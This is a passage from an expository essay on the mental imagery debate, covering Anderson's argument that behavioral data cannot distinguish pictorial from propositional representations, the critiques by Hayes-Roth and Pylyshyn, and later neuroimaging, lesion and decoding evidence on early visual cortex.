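These experiments count against part of Pylyshyn's null hypothesis, which holds that thinking with images uses the same format and the same mechanisms as any other thinking. If imagining stripes used no visual mechanisms, it is hard to see why it would affect which eye's pattern a person sees, or why a bright screen would interfere with it. The hypothesis could still be right about the format.

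## Anderson's argument that behavior cannot identify the format

For each kind of experiment so far, a program could get the same result without storing a picture. Anderson thought there was a general reason for this. In his 1978 paper he argued that if one theory of mental images fits people's behavior, someone can construct another theory that uses a different format and makes exactly the same predictions, including how long people take to respond. He therefore took a third position in the debate, that behavior could never establish whether images are pictures or descriptions.

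### Encoding, transformation and decoding

Anderson divides what a mind does with a representation into three functions:

- Encoding, *E*, turns a stimulus into an internal representation.
- Internal transformation, *T*, turns one internal representation into another.
- Decoding, *D*, turns an internal representation into a response.

Anderson counts a combination of representations as a representation, so *T* can also compare two shapes. An experimenter sees only the stimuli, the responses and when each occurs.

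Encoding belongs to the theory of the representation, because almost no predictions follow from a format alone. A theorist who says that people store GIVE(JOHN, MARY, BALL) also has to say when they store it, and should rule out, for example, their storing it after hearing "Fred eats pizza". *T* and *D* make up the theory of the processes. Anderson asks whether new processes can compensate for a change in the representation.

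Suppose a program is given a dot on a line and has to simulate the dot sliding to the right-hand end. It stores the line as a strip of five cells, with a 1 for the dot and a 0 for each empty cell. The operation *T* moves the 1 one cell to the right, and the operation *D* outputs "done" when the 1 reaches the last cell. A second program stores a proposition that gives the dot's position as a number, and adds 1 to that number at each step.

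| Stage | Strip of cells | Proposition |
|---|---|---|
| After encoding | 0 1 0 0 0 | AT(DOT, 2) |
| After one step | 0 0 1 0 0 | AT(DOT, 3) |
| After two steps | 0 0 0 1 0 | AT(DOT, 4) |
| After three steps | 0 0 0 0 1 | AT(DOT, 5) |
| Response | "done" | "done" |

Both programs take longer when the dot starts farther to the left. If their steps take equally long, someone who sees only the dot and the answer can't tell which program is running.

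### What the two formats must share

Anderson's proof requires a function *f* that pairs each representation in the first format with one in the second. In the example, *f* pairs 0 1 0 0 0 with AT(DOT, 2). He calls the requirement "preservation of internal distinctions", and it has three parts (an asterisk marks anything that belongs to the second theory):

1. *f* is one-to-one, so two different representations in the first format never have the same partner in the second.
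2. A computer could work out the inverse, *f*⁻¹, which leads from the second format back to the first.
3. The two theories encode every stimulus *S* as partners: *f*⁻¹(*E*∗(*S*)) = *E*(*S*).

The inverse must be computable because the second theory's processes use it, and no one could specify a process with an uncomputable step.

A description that leaves out too much cannot reproduce the first program's behavior. Suppose the second program stored NEAR-LEFT-END(DOT) whenever the dot was in either of the first two cells. It would have to treat those two cases alike, although the first program needs four steps for one and three for the other. Behavior can therefore rule out a format that loses information people evidently have, as the umbrella experiment ruled out the idea that an image is only a label. Anderson's claim concerns formats that keep all the information.

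He also gives a method for finding *f*, which takes a representation in the first format, finds a stimulus that could have produced it, and encodes that stimulus in the second format. In symbols, *f* = *E*∗∘*E*⁻¹, where ∘ means that the function on the right is applied first. The method works if both encodings are "primitive recursive", which roughly means that one can set a limit in advance on how much computation they need. Anderson finds it hard to imagine that the brain computes anything more demanding. He also takes it as agreed that propositions can express all the information in a picture, which Kosslyn and Pomerantz had explicitly accepted.

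The result also applies beyond pictures and propositions. On the same assumptions, a theory that stores a copy of each stimulus can mimic virtually any other theory.

The recipe has a gap because it covers only internal states that some stimulus could produce. It covers the representation of a letter tilted by 40 degrees, for example, since an experimenter could show a letter at that angle. But no stimulus could produce the state "the first two corners match and the third is still unchecked", so the theorist has no stimulus to work back to. A theorist could pair that state with some unused proposition, but would have to choose the pairing separately.

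### Constructing the mimic

Once *f* is available, the processes of the second theory are easy to write down:

*T*∗ = *f*∘*T*∘*f*⁻¹

*D*∗ = *D*∘*f*⁻¹

In the second theory, the mind transforms a proposition by converting it into the first theory's format, applying the first theory's process, and converting the result back. To respond, it converts the proposition into that format and applies the first theory's decoding.

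Suppose that in the original theory a stimulus *S* leads to the representation *I*₁, *T* turns *I*₁ into *I*₂, and *D* turns *I*₂ into the response *R*. The second theory then goes through these steps:

1. *E*∗(*S*) = *f*(*I*₁), by the third condition.
2. *T*∗(*f*(*I*₁)) = *f*(*T*(*f*⁻¹(*f*(*I*₁)))) = *f*(*T*(*I*₁)) = *f*(*I*₂).
3. *D*∗(*f*(*I*₂)) = *D*(*f*⁻¹(*f*(*I*₂))) = *D*(*I*₂) = *R*.

Each *f*⁻¹ cancels the *f* before it. After any number of transformations, the second theory's representation is still the partner of the original theory's, and both theories produce the same response.

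This result is stronger than matching the original's answers, because the mimic has one state for every state of the original. Presenting test shapes partway through a mental rotation, as Cooper did, would not distinguish the two, because when the original has an image of a polygon at 60 degrees, the mimic has a description of it at 60 degrees.

### The extra assumption about time

Taking the same number of steps produces the same response times only if each step takes equally long in the mimic and the original. *T*∗ consists of *T* plus two conversions, so it should be slower. Anderson has to assume that the mimic can carry out *T* faster than the original can, and that it converts quickly enough for the total time to be the same.

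If one step of *T* takes 30 milliseconds in the original theory and each of the two conversions takes 8, the mimic has 14 milliseconds left for *T* itself, so it has to run *T* about twice as fast. If each conversion took more than 15 milliseconds, no increase in speed would be enough. Anderson answered that nobody knew enough about the brain to exclude the speeds a mimic would need, though he accepted that better knowledge of physiology might exclude them.

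Matching the times is harder when the figures differ in complexity, because converting a complicated figure probably takes longer than converting a simple one. If the original theory predicts that all figures rotate at the same speed, the mimic has to rotate complicated figures faster, by exactly enough to make up for the extra conversion time. The proof allows this, but nothing in the mimic theory would explain it. Matching the times therefore requires a separate and rather convenient assumption, whereas the match between states follows from the algebra.

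### The letter R in two formats

Anderson used Cooper and Shepard's task to show that mimicry need not be so contrived. In this task, people judge whether a tilted letter is normal or a mirror image.

Anderson's picture model stores the letter as a matrix of 1s and 0s, and *E* copies the stimulus into it. *T* repeatedly turns the matrix by a small angle about its center until certain features show that the letter is upright. *D* then compares the matrix with a stored upright letter by adding up the distances from the filled cells of one to the nearest filled cells of the other. If the total is small enough, the answer is yes.

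The propositional model describes an R with 24 propositions about six lines (S1 to S6) and the six points where they meet or end (P1 to P6). These are some of them:

```
COMPRISE(R, S1, S2, S3, S4, S5, S6)
STRAIGHT(S1, P1, P2)       the top bar
HALF-CIRCLE(S6, P2, P4)    the curve
LENGTH(S1, 10)
ANGLE(S1, S2, 90)
AXIS(R, P3)
VECTOR-ANGLE(P1, 90)       top of the stem
VECTOR-ANGLE(P2, 63)       right end of the top bar
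VECTOR-ANGLE(P4, 0)        right end of the middle bar
VECTOR-ANGLE(P5, 270)      foot of the stem
VECTOR-ANGLE(P6, 315)      foot of the leg
```

The VECTOR-ANGLE entries give each point's direction from P3, where the middle bar meets the stem. P2, for example, is 10 units to the right of P3 and 20 above it, so its angle is about 63 degrees, the arctangent of 20/10. Encoding takes more work here, because the program has to find the lines in the display. It also can't label the letter as "R" before recognizing it, so it uses an arbitrary symbol at first.

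Since the picture model's encoding changes nothing, *f* is *E*∗. The guaranteed *T*∗ would draw the letter from its description, turn the drawing slightly and describe it again. But a counterclockwise turn of 10 degrees only adds 10 to each of the five VECTOR-ANGLE numbers, because the letter's lengths and the angles between its lines stay the same. The description model can do that addition directly, without drawing anything, and it takes as many steps as the picture model.

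*D*∗ compares the resulting description with a stored one. In a mirror-image R, the lengths are the same but some directions differ, with P4 at 180 degrees instead of 0. In Anderson's subjective estimate, the propositional model was the more plausible of the two.

The example is convincing about clean letters, which is all he claimed for it. These 24 propositions can't record a smudge or an uneven line, as a matrix can, so *f* would not be one-to-one for messier displays unless the description became much longer.

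The shortcut also doesn't exactly reproduce the matrix model's behavior. In a 10-degree turn, a filled cell two columns to the right of the center should move up by about a third of a row, so a program that rounds to the nearest cell after every step leaves it in place. A cell ten columns out moves up two rows. After several steps, the outer parts of the letter have turned and the middle has not. The guaranteed *T*∗ reproduces this distortion because it uses the matrix, but adding 10 to five numbers does not. An experimenter could therefore compare these two particular models by examining people's mistakes about fine detail. Either theorist could then repair the losing model by using a finer grid or adding some random error to the angles.

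### Whether the mimic contains a picture

One objection to the formula *f*∘*T*∘*f*⁻¹ is that it reintroduces the original theory. A mind that stored propositions but drew an array whenever it had to rotate something would have depictive images. Kosslyn's program works much like this, since it builds its images from information stored in another form. If this were the only possible mimic, the formula would not help the propositional side.

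Anderson replied that the formula proves only that some suitable process exists. The simplest process may be quite different from the one the formula gives, as with the letter R, and he said he had always found a simpler one in actual examples. He also sympathized with people who feel that the difference between two theories becomes almost meaningless if their operations correspond one to one.

These replies fit different conclusions. If the difference between the theories is meaningless, there is no fact for experiments to uncover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the paper as an argument that the question of whether images are pictures or descriptions is ill posed. But Anderson also thought that physiological evidence could in principle decide the question, which makes sense only if it has an answer. More of what he wrote fits the view that the question has an answer but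 behavior can't reveal it.

On that reading, a theory that rotates hidden matrices is no real alternative to a picture theory, so the propositional side needs a shortcut that avoids the matrices. The proof doesn't supply one, and theorists have to find one for each task. This has been easy enough for rotation, scanning and size comparison to make Anderson's expectation reasonable, but the expectation is still a generalization from these cases.

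### Hayes-Roth's five fallacies

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argued that the theorem didn't support Anderson's conclusions. He attributed five mistaken beliefs to Anderson:

1. Behavioral data can't distinguish between alternative models.
2. An invertible function relates the corresponding states of alternative theories of representation.
3. Propositional models can account for the data that support image models, and so deserve equal credibility.
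4. Propositional descriptions make parsimonious models.
5. Image models can't support theoretical or empirical research unless someone has made them fully explicit.

The objection to the invertible function is the most serious, because the proof starts from that function. Anderson didn't say that every pair of theories has one, but he did say that propositional theory and Paivio's dual coding theory can mimic each other, on the grounds that one "seems" able to define the function. He never defined it for the whole of either theory, and Hayes-Roth was right that its existence needs to be shown.

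Imagery researchers had often expected results that propositional theorists explained only afterwards. Anderson replied that these expectations usually came from intuition. Where researchers had derived a result, they had needed assumptions about processes, so the credit belonged to the representation and process together. He added that every current theory is wrong somewhere, and that theorists normally respond to a surprise by modifying the theory. That is fair for one surprise, but a theory that needs a new modification after every experiment is still less credible than one that led people to run the experiments. Anderson conceded that modifications can make a theory less parsimonious.

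The other three descriptions of his view are less accurate. Anderson said that behavior can refute a particular model, along with every model that mimics it exactly. He leaned toward the view that the mind uses several formats rather than only propositions, because this would be more efficient. Although he complained that imagery theorists had not said what an image is, he thought the picture metaphor had led to fruitful research on scanning and rotation.

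Hayes-Roth thought that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively, and that analog theories of imagery seem to involve such differences. The first claim is true of any system whose processes are fixed. But Anderson's proof works only if the processes can change along with the format, so an obvious way to resist it is to find out which processes the mind has.

### Pylyshyn's appeal to the architecture

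Pylyshyn took this approach in a 1979 critique. He wanted psychologists to be able to discover the format of a representation, though he did not want to rescue picture theories, which he had been attacking for years. Pylyshyn (1988) returned to the subject with some impatience in *Rules and Representations*, asking who pays attention to the crank who says that nobody can tell whether the earth is round or flat.

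Part of his answer is that psychology is in the same position as any other science. Physicists don't doubt their best theory just because a theory nobody has formulated might fit the same evidence. A claim can also be sound before anyone knows how to test it, as long as it is clear what would make it true. This reply works well against anyone who concludes from the proof that images have no particular format. It is less effective against Anderson's narrower claim, because Anderson gives instructions for constructing the rival theory, and they cover future experiments on behavior as well as past ones.

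Pylyshyn also asks for more than matching predictions. He calls two theories weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs by different mechanisms, and strongly equivalent if they produce them in the same way. He imagines two theories that predict the same response times. One uses an equation to calculate the time, while in the other the time corresponds to the number of operations the mind performs. He expects nearly every psychologist to prefer the second.

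This is a good reason to reject a mimic that needs a different increase in speed for every figure. But it doesn't help us choose between the two models of the letter R, because in both the time depends on the number of small turns.

*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* states the general problem that if two programs behave identically, any evidence favoring one of them must be indirect evidence about the states between input and output. It says Pylyshyn took the main evidence of this kind to be "relative complexity evidence", which compares how much processing different inputs require.

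Pylyshyn remarks that Anderson sometimes overlooks the difference between input-output behavior and evidence about the steps in between. This seems unfair, since Anderson designed the mimic to match the original step by step. Anderson's construction is more vulnerable to the objection that a mind can take only certain steps. Pylyshyn attributes this limit to the functional architecture, whose basic operations all mental processes have to share.

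Suppose experiments on other tasks showed that people can set an imagined angle to any value in one basic operation, so that they picture a clock hand at six as quickly as at one, wherever it was before. Theorists who proposed a propositional account of letter rotation would then have to explain why people use small steps to rotate imagined letters. If imagined angles changed gradually in every task, the small steps would probably belong to the architecture, and theorists could no longer add or remove them to suit one experiment. Either result would still be behavioral evidence, but it would narrow the choice of theories because the same operations have to serve for many tasks.

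Anderson had already acknowledged in 1978 that behavior might be enough to identify a theory if psychologists could justify limits on the range of acceptable ones. He thought nobody had done so, and that the unstated rules about what a theory could assume changed from one researcher to the next. He also suspected that processes are nearly as hard to identify as formats, because a change in encoding and decoding can hide a change in the transformation between them. He replied to both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

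Pylyshyn faces a further difficulty because Anderson's proof applies to theories of the whole mind as well as to theories of one task. If a theory's architecture has ten basic operations, the theory that mimics it has ten corresponding ones, which recur in the same tasks. To reject the mimic, someone has to show that its operations are not basic, and Pylyshyn's test of cognitive penetrability can't always do this. His approach shows what kind of evidence would help, but doesn't by itself settle whether images are depictive.

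### Evidence from physiology

Anderson considered three criteria besides behavior: physiology, parsimony and efficiency.

Physiology could provide the most direct evidence of a representation's format. If scientists opened the brain and found a grid of data corresponding to a picture of an object, one could still deny that the brain stores a picture, but Anderson thought this would take unacceptable skepticism. His main concern was that neuroscientists had found nothing like it, and that inferring the format from their actual evidence took more steps than inferring it from behavior.

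The main evidence then available was that the right half of the brain is better at spatial tasks and the left half at language. This could be true even if the whole brain stored propositions. The right half might store propositions about appearances and the left half propositions about words, or both halves might use the same propositions with different procedures. A 1975 experiment by Patterson and Bradshaw favored the second explanation. People learned faces, then compared them with test faces. They did better with test faces shown to the right half of the brain when the comparison was easy, and with those shown to the left half when it was hard. Different storage wouldn't explain this, since people learned the faces under the same conditions in both cases.

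Later brain research produced much more detailed evidence, although Pylyshyn (2002) denied that even this shows images to be depictive.

### How many formats there are

The other two criteria could show how many formats the mind uses, in Anderson's view, but not what those formats are like.

Parsimony favors a single format, because if the mind converts pictures and words into one abstract code, psychologists need only one set of laws for memory and thought. Evidence that visual and verbal information obey different laws would therefore count against a single code. A propositional theorist could respond that some processes apply only to propositions with visual content. Such restrictions are natural in a production system, a program made of rules that each apply only when their conditions are met. But a theory that needed many such rules would lose the simplicity that favored a single code.

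Anderson thought that efficiency favored three formats. He drew an analogy with the programming language Lisp, which originally stored everything as lists. A later version, Interlisp, added arrays for information laid out along dimensions and strings for information in sequence, because lists handled both far less efficiently. People also deal with spatial layouts, verbal sequences and abstract facts, so he thought evolution would have favored a separate format for each. He found this argument compelling, and noted that parsimony led to the opposite conclusion.

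Experiments can bear on this. In 1973 Nielson and Smith found that the complexity of a face didn't affect how quickly people recognized it if they had stored it as a whole, but did if they had stored a verbal description. A theory with one format could reproduce this result. It would have to suppose that the mind can check any number of features at once, and that it holds back from doing so when the features came from words. Anderson called this assumption outrageously inefficient. (He also doubted that anyone can really process unlimited detail at no cost, and suspected that the experiments had not used complex enough material.)

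The argument from efficiency assumes that the mind is efficient and that we know how to measure its efficiency. Anderson and a colleague had proposed measuring it by the efficiency of a computer simulation, though Anderson didn't expect general agreement. An operation that is slow on a 1970s computer, which does one thing at a time, may be fast in a brain, where billions of cells work at once.

### Building models anyway

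Some of Anderson's colleagues reacted with disbelief or dismay because his argument seemed to make cognitive psychology impossible. He thought psychologists only needed to change their aim, and should try to build one model that accounts for a wide range of human intelligence instead of trying to distinguish it from every possible equivalent. No model at the time came close to accounting for all the imagery results. He pointed out that physicists made progress while they had both wave and particle models of light, each convenient for different calculations.

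Anderson even found equivalence reassuring, because if the brain doesn't work as one version of a model describes, an equivalent version may still be true. But this doesn't help someone who wants to know whether images are depictive, because the part of the model that would still hold doesn't depend on the format.

*Modelling mental imagery in the ACT-R cognitive architecture* follows the approach Anderson recommended. ACT-R descends from his ACT model, and the paper extends it so that objects have a spatial extent and a small set of mathematical functions can change their spatial representations. Its models closely fit people's times both for scanning Kosslyn's island map and for rotating Shepard and Metzler's block figures. Using one set of functions for both tasks is the kind of constraint that Pylyshyn wanted. But functions of this type, which turn, shift or stretch things, operate on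 coordinates, and these could be either numbers in propositions, as in the description of the letter R, or positions in what Kosslyn called a functional space.

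## Brain evidence and the claim that the debate has ended

Anderson had accepted that physiological evidence might identify the format of an image even if behavioral evidence could not. By the early 1990s, brain scanners could show roughly which visual areas were active while people imagined things, and Kosslyn's group used them to look for the visual buffer.

### A map on the cortex

Signals from the eyes first reach the cortex in the primary visual cortex, also called area 17 or V1, at the back of the brain. Each neuron there responds only to a small patch of the visual field, on average about one degree wide (Koenig-Robert, Pace and Pearson, 2026, *Spiking the Mind*). V1 is a retinotopic map, in which neighboring cells respond to neighboring points of the visual field. When someone looks at a triangle, a shape very like a triangle could be traced in the activity of their V1 (Nanay, 2021,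 *Imagining one experience to be another*). Neurons higher in the visual system, in the temporal lobe, respond to patches around 30 degrees wide, and their responses depend more on what an object is than on exactly where it is.

Pylyshyn describes a 1982 experiment in which Roger Tootell and colleagues trained macaques to stare at the center of a pattern of flashing lights and gave them a radioactive tracer that collects in active cells. When the researchers killed the animals and examined V1, they found a recognizable copy of the pattern. Anderson thought it would take unacceptable skepticism to explain away a grid of data much like this one, but the macaques were seeing the pattern, not imagining it.

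Kosslyn (2005), in *Mental Images and the Brain*, gives the argument that connects such maps to imagery. Early visual cortex (V1 and the areas next to it) supports depictive representations when people see. If it also plays a functional role when they imagine, that is strong evidence that imagery doesn't rely only on the kind of representation that underlies language. The "if" covers several separate claims:

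1. Early visual cortex contains information about what the person is imagining.
2. The information has a spatial layout there, so that neighboring parts of the image occupy neighboring places on the cortex.
3. The person uses that information to do imagery tasks.
4. The layout itself affects how the person does them.

Kosslyn's explanations of scanning and image size need all four. An experiment can support one of them and say nothing about the others.

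### Large letters and small letters

V1 represents the center of gaze at its rear and the edges of the visual field farther forward. A small image in the center of the buffer should therefore produce activity toward the rear, and a large image should produce more activity farther forward.

*In search of occipital activation during visual mental imagery* (Kosslyn and Ochsner, 1994) describes a test of this with 16 people, using positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks blood flow. The participants closed their eyes, imagined a capital letter at a large or small size, and judged whether it had some property, such as a curved line. Brain activity shifted in the predicted direction. People usually take longer to judge small images, but three participants didn't, so they may not have been using imagery. When the researchers left them out, the shift became statistically stronger.

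In *Topographical representations of mental images in primary visual cortex* (1995), Kosslyn and colleagues again found that the size of an image was systematically related to the place of greatest activity. They found this when they compared imagery with a task in which people heard the same spoken cues but formed no images. They did not find it when they compared imagery with rest, because visual cortex was already active during rest.

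Per Roland's laboratory had repeatedly found no activity in early visual cortex during imagery. But it had used rest as the comparison, which could hide activity caused by imagery because people who are resting may daydream. Suppose V1's activity is 100 units without imagery, 104 during a daydream and 105 during the imagery task. Subtracting a scan taken during the daydream leaves an increase of one unit instead of five. Kosslyn and Ochsner also doubted that some of Roland's tasks needed images at all. In one, people saw seven circles of different sizes and later pointed to where each had been, in order of size. They could have done this by memorizing the pointing movements.

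Better comparisons didn't end the disagreement. The 2015 review by Pearson and colleagues counts at least 20 studies between 1993 and 2010 that measured the level of activity in early visual areas during imagery. Slightly more than half found significant activity. Researchers don't dispute that higher visual areas are active during imagery.

Pylyshyn thought the size experiments showed less than Kosslyn claimed, even if the results were right. They showed that a larger image activates a different place in the brain, not a larger area. Kosslyn had said that people are slower with small images because detail is harder to make out in a small display, and a change of place doesn't explain that difficulty.

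This seems a little too strict. In a retinotopic map, the strokes of a large letter should be farther from the center than those of a small one, so the activity should shift with letter size. But one shift in one direction is weak evidence of a whole map, because a brain that stored descriptions of large things in one spot and descriptions of small things a centimeter farther back would show the same shift.

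A 2004 experiment by Klein and colleagues makes that alternative harder to believe. *Uncovering the Role of the Early Visual Cortex in Visual Mental Imagery* (Dijkstra, 2024) describes the experiment, in which participants imagined horizontal or vertical bow-tie shapes. Imagining the horizontal shape activated the part of the map that represents the horizontal midline of the visual field, and imagining the vertical shape activated the part that represents the vertical midline. A theorist could add two more storage places for descriptions, but their positions would again have to match the map of the visual field by coincidence.

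Tacit knowledge doesn't do much to explain the scans either, because people don't know how their visual cortex is arranged. Pylyshyn would have to say that simulating the sight of a bow tie engages the visual system much as seeing one does. That may be true, but he would then be conceding most of what the scans were meant to show.

### Identifying an imagined painting

Later researchers looked at patterns of brain activity instead of the overall level. In a typical decoding experiment, people look at pictures in a scanner, and a program learns which activity pattern goes with which picture. The researchers then ask people to imagine one of the pictures and use the program to identify it from their brain activity. If the program does better than chance, the activity pattern for imagining a picture resembles the one for seeing it. Dijkstra cites studies that successfully decoded imagined stripes,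 letters, objects and shapes from activity in early visual cortex.

By itself, this shows only that the information is present. Suppose that, in both seeing and imagining, one scattered group of cells were active for the proposition VERTICAL(STRIPES) and another for HORIZONTAL(STRIPES). The program would learn to tell them apart just as easily, although neither group would look like stripes.

Naselaris and colleagues (2015), in *A voxel-wise encoding model for early visual areas decodes mental images of remembered scenes*, used a more demanding method. They modeled each voxel, a small block of tissue that the scanner measures as a unit. The model specified where in the visual field the voxel responded, and to what orientation and fineness of detail. They fitted it to scans of people looking at works of art, then used it to identify which work a person was imagining. Pearson and colleagues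 report that it could pick out the right work from thousands of randomly selected images. It was less accurate for imagined works than for viewed ones, but much better than chance.

The accuracy also depended on how each voxel was tuned to these simple visual features. This supports the claim about layout as well as the claim about information, because the model relied on the location of each voxel's patch of the visual field. The evidence is less precise than Tootell's evidence from macaques, though. The program had to choose the best match from a collection, and a rough and incomplete layout could be enough for that.

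The patterns also follow changes people make to their images. In an experiment that Pearson and colleagues describe, people either held a striped pattern in memory or mentally rotated one to a new angle. A program trained on V1's patterns from the memory trials identified the rotated stripes as accurately as the remembered ones. So V1 contained information about the result of the rotation, which people had never been shown on that trial.

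However, the experimenter's program can detect a pattern that no other part of the brain uses, just as a mechanic can diagnose an engine from noise that doesn't drive the car. Decoding also works in some people who report no mental images, so whatever it detects isn't sufficient for the experience.

### Stimulation, surgery and blindness

In a 1994 commentary published alongside Kosslyn and Ochsner's, Morris Moscovitch, Marlene Behrmann and Gordon Winocur pointed out that scans of healthy people can't show whether an active area is necessary. To find out, researchers have to see what happens when the area stops working.

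In 1999 Kosslyn's group aimed repeated magnetic pulses through the skull at area 17 to briefly disrupt the cortex there. People did worse on an imagery task afterward. Pylyshyn objected that nobody had established how far the disruption spread, and that the study didn't measure its effect on comparable tasks without imagery. If the pulses slowed people by 200 milliseconds on both the imagery task and mental arithmetic, the effect would not be specific to imagery. This is a reasonable objection to one experiment, and a study with a different control task could answer it.

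Surgery provided a second test. In 1992 Martha Farah and colleagues studied a patient before and after surgeons removed one of her occipital lobes, which contain V1. They used Kosslyn's overflow task, in which a person imagines walking toward an object until it no longer fits in the image. Kosslyn and Ochsner report that the largest angle her images could fill fell by about half. If an imagined 3-meter-long elephant had overflowed at 8.5 meters before the operation, it would have overflowed at about 17 meters afterwards.

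Kosslyn and Ochsner concluded that visual cortex contributes to imagery, but Pylyshyn offered another explanation. The patient had nearly a year to get used to her narrower field of view before the imagery test, so when the researchers asked her to imagine approaching something, she may have simulated how things now looked to her. Pylyshyn suggested testing a patient with a similar loss from retinal damage, which would leave the cortex intact. If that patient's images also shrank, tacit knowledge would be the better explanation. Without that comparison, the result is suggestive but is consistent with either explanation.

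Other patients seem to count against the claim that V1 contains the display. People with cortical blindness have working eyes but can't see because their visual cortex is damaged. Pylyshyn cites several who could still form mental images. Defenders of Kosslyn's theory usually explain such cases by saying that imagery and vision share only some of their machinery, so damage can affect one and spare the other. That works for damage elsewhere in the visual system, but if V1 contains the display, imagery should need it. Pylyshyn acknowledges, though, that some of these patients may still have had some working visual cortex.

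In a commentary on Pylyshyn's article, Paolo Bartolomeo and Sylvie Chokron concluded from many such cases that occipital damage is neither necessary nor sufficient to impair imagery. Losing the ability to visualize an object's shape or color does seem to require extensive damage to the left temporal lobe. Consistent with this, a 2021 meta-analysis of brain scans by Alfredo Spagna, Bartolomeo and colleagues linked visual imagery to a region of the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the temporal lobe, but not to early visual cortex.

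Bartolomeo and Chokron also describe patients who are harder for Pylyshyn to explain. After damage to the right side of the brain, some people ignore whatever is on their left, and a few also do this in imagination. When asked to describe a familiar place from one viewpoint, they leave out details on the left, but when asked to imagine it from the opposite side, they mention those details and leave out the ones now on their left. They are usually unaware of the problem, so they can hardly be acting out what they know about it.

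These patients show that people can use a representation organized by left and right, as seen from an imagined position. The representation needn't be a picture, because a list could tag each building as LEFT or RIGHT of the viewer, and the damaged brain could fail to search the entries tagged LEFT. The damage is also usually in the temporal and parietal lobes, far forward of V1.

### Activity that doesn't rise

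Dijkstra thinks the question of whether early visual cortex is active during imagery is badly posed, and that researchers should ask how its activity relates to the details of the image. When someone watches a tree in the wind, the pattern of activity in V1 changes with every movement of a branch or of their eyes. An experimenter who looked for V1 neurons that stayed active throughout would find very few, and might conclude that V1 has no role in seeing trees.

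Mental images are even less stable, and experimenters often don't specify how large an imagined object should be or where it should appear. Averaging over trials blurs the patterns. Dijkstra argues that a meta-analysis of such studies is especially likely to miss activity in early visual cortex and to find it in higher areas whose responses change less with size and position. This argument is a good reason not to treat Spagna's result as proof that V1 is uninvolved, but it doesn't explain why the left fusiform region in particular should matter.

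There may also be a physical reason for weak activity. In seeing, signals travel up from the eyes. In imagining, they travel down from higher areas, and Koenig-Robert and colleagues argue that such feedback mostly adjusts the firing of early visual neurons without making them fire. They propose that imagery reshapes the activity that is always going on in V1, largely by suppressing cells that don't fit the image. Here are some invented firing rates for nine cells and a vertical bar:

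```
At rest      Seeing the bar    Imagining the bar
5  5  5      5  20  5          3  5  3
5  5  5      5  20  5          3  5  3
5  5  5      5  20  5          3  5  3
```

Seeing the bar doubles total V1 activity from 45 to 90, while imagining it lowers the total to 33. The middle column stands out in both cases, so a decoding program could find the bar in either, but researchers who measured only the total would conclude that imagery switches V1 off. A pattern made by suppression could also be depictive, since its parts and the distances between them match those of the bar.

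No one has tested the hypothesis directly. Brain scans measure blood flow or metabolism, which are only indirect signs of neurons firing. Koenig-Robert and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that nobody had yet recorded neurons firing in a person's early visual areas during imagery. Surgeons place electrodes in people's brains only for medical reasons, usually to treat epilepsy, and rarely in those areas.

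The recordings that do exist come from deeper in the temporal lobe, in regions important for memory. In 2000 Gabriel Kreiman and colleagues found that neurons there fired more when people imagined particular things, and that 88% had the same preference during seeing and imagining. A later study found that some of these neurons also responded to the thing's written name. A cell that fires for both a person's face and that person's name is closer to a label than to part of a picture, so the clearest evidence of neurons firing during imagery does little to settle whether mental images are depictive.

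Dijkstra describes early results from scans that separate the layers of the cortex. In these, imagery involved only the deep layers of early visual cortex, whereas illusions that look real also involved the layers near the surface. Imagining and seeing may therefore use the same map in different ways, which could help explain why people rarely confuse the two.

She answers the cases of cortical blindness by arguing that early visual cortex is needed only for fine detail. Kosslyn and Ochsner had suggested something similar in 1994. Patients without a working V1 might be able to decide whether an object is taller than it is wide, which takes a coarse image, but not whether an animal's ears stick up above its skull, which takes a sharper one.

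Dijkstra's account would reconcile much of the evidence, but it could also become hard to disprove, since any study that finds no activity in V1 can be explained by saying the images weren't detailed enough. Patients with no working V1 could provide a test. If one of them could imagine fine stripes and compare them accurately, that would be strong evidence against the account. Dijkstra says that controlled studies of this kind still need to be done.

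### What Pearson and Kosslyn said was over

In 2015 Pearson and Kosslyn published *The heterogeneity of mental representation: Ending the imagery debate*. In a review with two other researchers that year, they also wrote that recent findings were "effectively ending" the debate. Kosslyn had already announced an end to it in 1994, when he subtitled his book *Image and Brain* "The Resolution of the Imagery Debate".

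The claim is narrower than the subtitle. In Pearson and Kosslyn's view, the debate was about whether the mind stores all information as propositions or can use at least two formats. They conclude that people don't always rely on propositions and can also use at least one other format, depictive representation. They don't say that all mental images are depictive, or that images contain no propositions. They propose that researchers now try to characterize all the forms of human mental representation.

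Put this way, the claim requires only that people sometimes rely on a depictive representation. Patients who imagine things without V1 wouldn't refute it, and neither would Spagna's meta-analysis, since other people or other tasks might still involve a depictive format. If true, the claim would still refute Pylyshyn's null hypothesis.

Pylyshyn had already replied to earlier claims that the debate was over by saying that it depends on what the debate was about. In *Is the "imagery debate" over?*, he recalls a long-running disagreement with the psychologist Jacques Mehler, who trusted brain data as a way to choose between psychological theories. Pylyshyn saw little reason for this optimism. He agreed that thinking with images differs in some way from thinking without them, and that the visual system is involved, but he disputed that anyone relies on a depictive format. Pearson and Kosslyn's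 case therefore depends on the word "rely".

### Whether the layout does any work

Pylyshyn asks what would follow if scientists found a perfect copy of a mental image on the surface of V1. People have known about the image on the retina for centuries, and knowing about it did not explain how vision works. People might use the copy in V1 as the representation for answering questions, or it might be a by-product of some other process that produces their answers. He compares the copy to an animated display on a computer screen, whose movements depend on instructions stored elsewhere.

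He also lists ways in which images don't behave like patterns on a retinotopic map:

- An afterimage, such as the spot left by a camera flash, looks larger when you look at a more distant wall. An imagined spot doesn't grow in this way.
- People can read a written three-by-three grid of letters in any order. When they imagine the grid, some orders are very hard, such as the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right.
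- People rotate objects in depth about as easily as in the plane of the page, but the map on the cortex has only two dimensions.

Defenders of depiction can answer each of these objections. Afterimages may depend on signals from the eyes that imagery doesn't produce, imagined letters fade, and other brain areas could add depth to the flat map. Pylyshyn complains that defenders then appeal to the properties of a map when they fit the data and set them aside when they don't. That is fair about some of the answers, but a flat map that works with other systems is an ordinary idea, and Kosslyn's program always included more than the array.

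Another difficulty is that V1 devotes far more tissue to the center of gaze than to the edges. Suppose the first five degrees out from the center take up 35 millimeters of cortex and the next five take up 11. If scanning an image meant moving across V1 at a steady speed, the first five degrees would take more than three times as long as the next five. In the island experiment, however, scanning times rose almost in a straight line with distance on the map.

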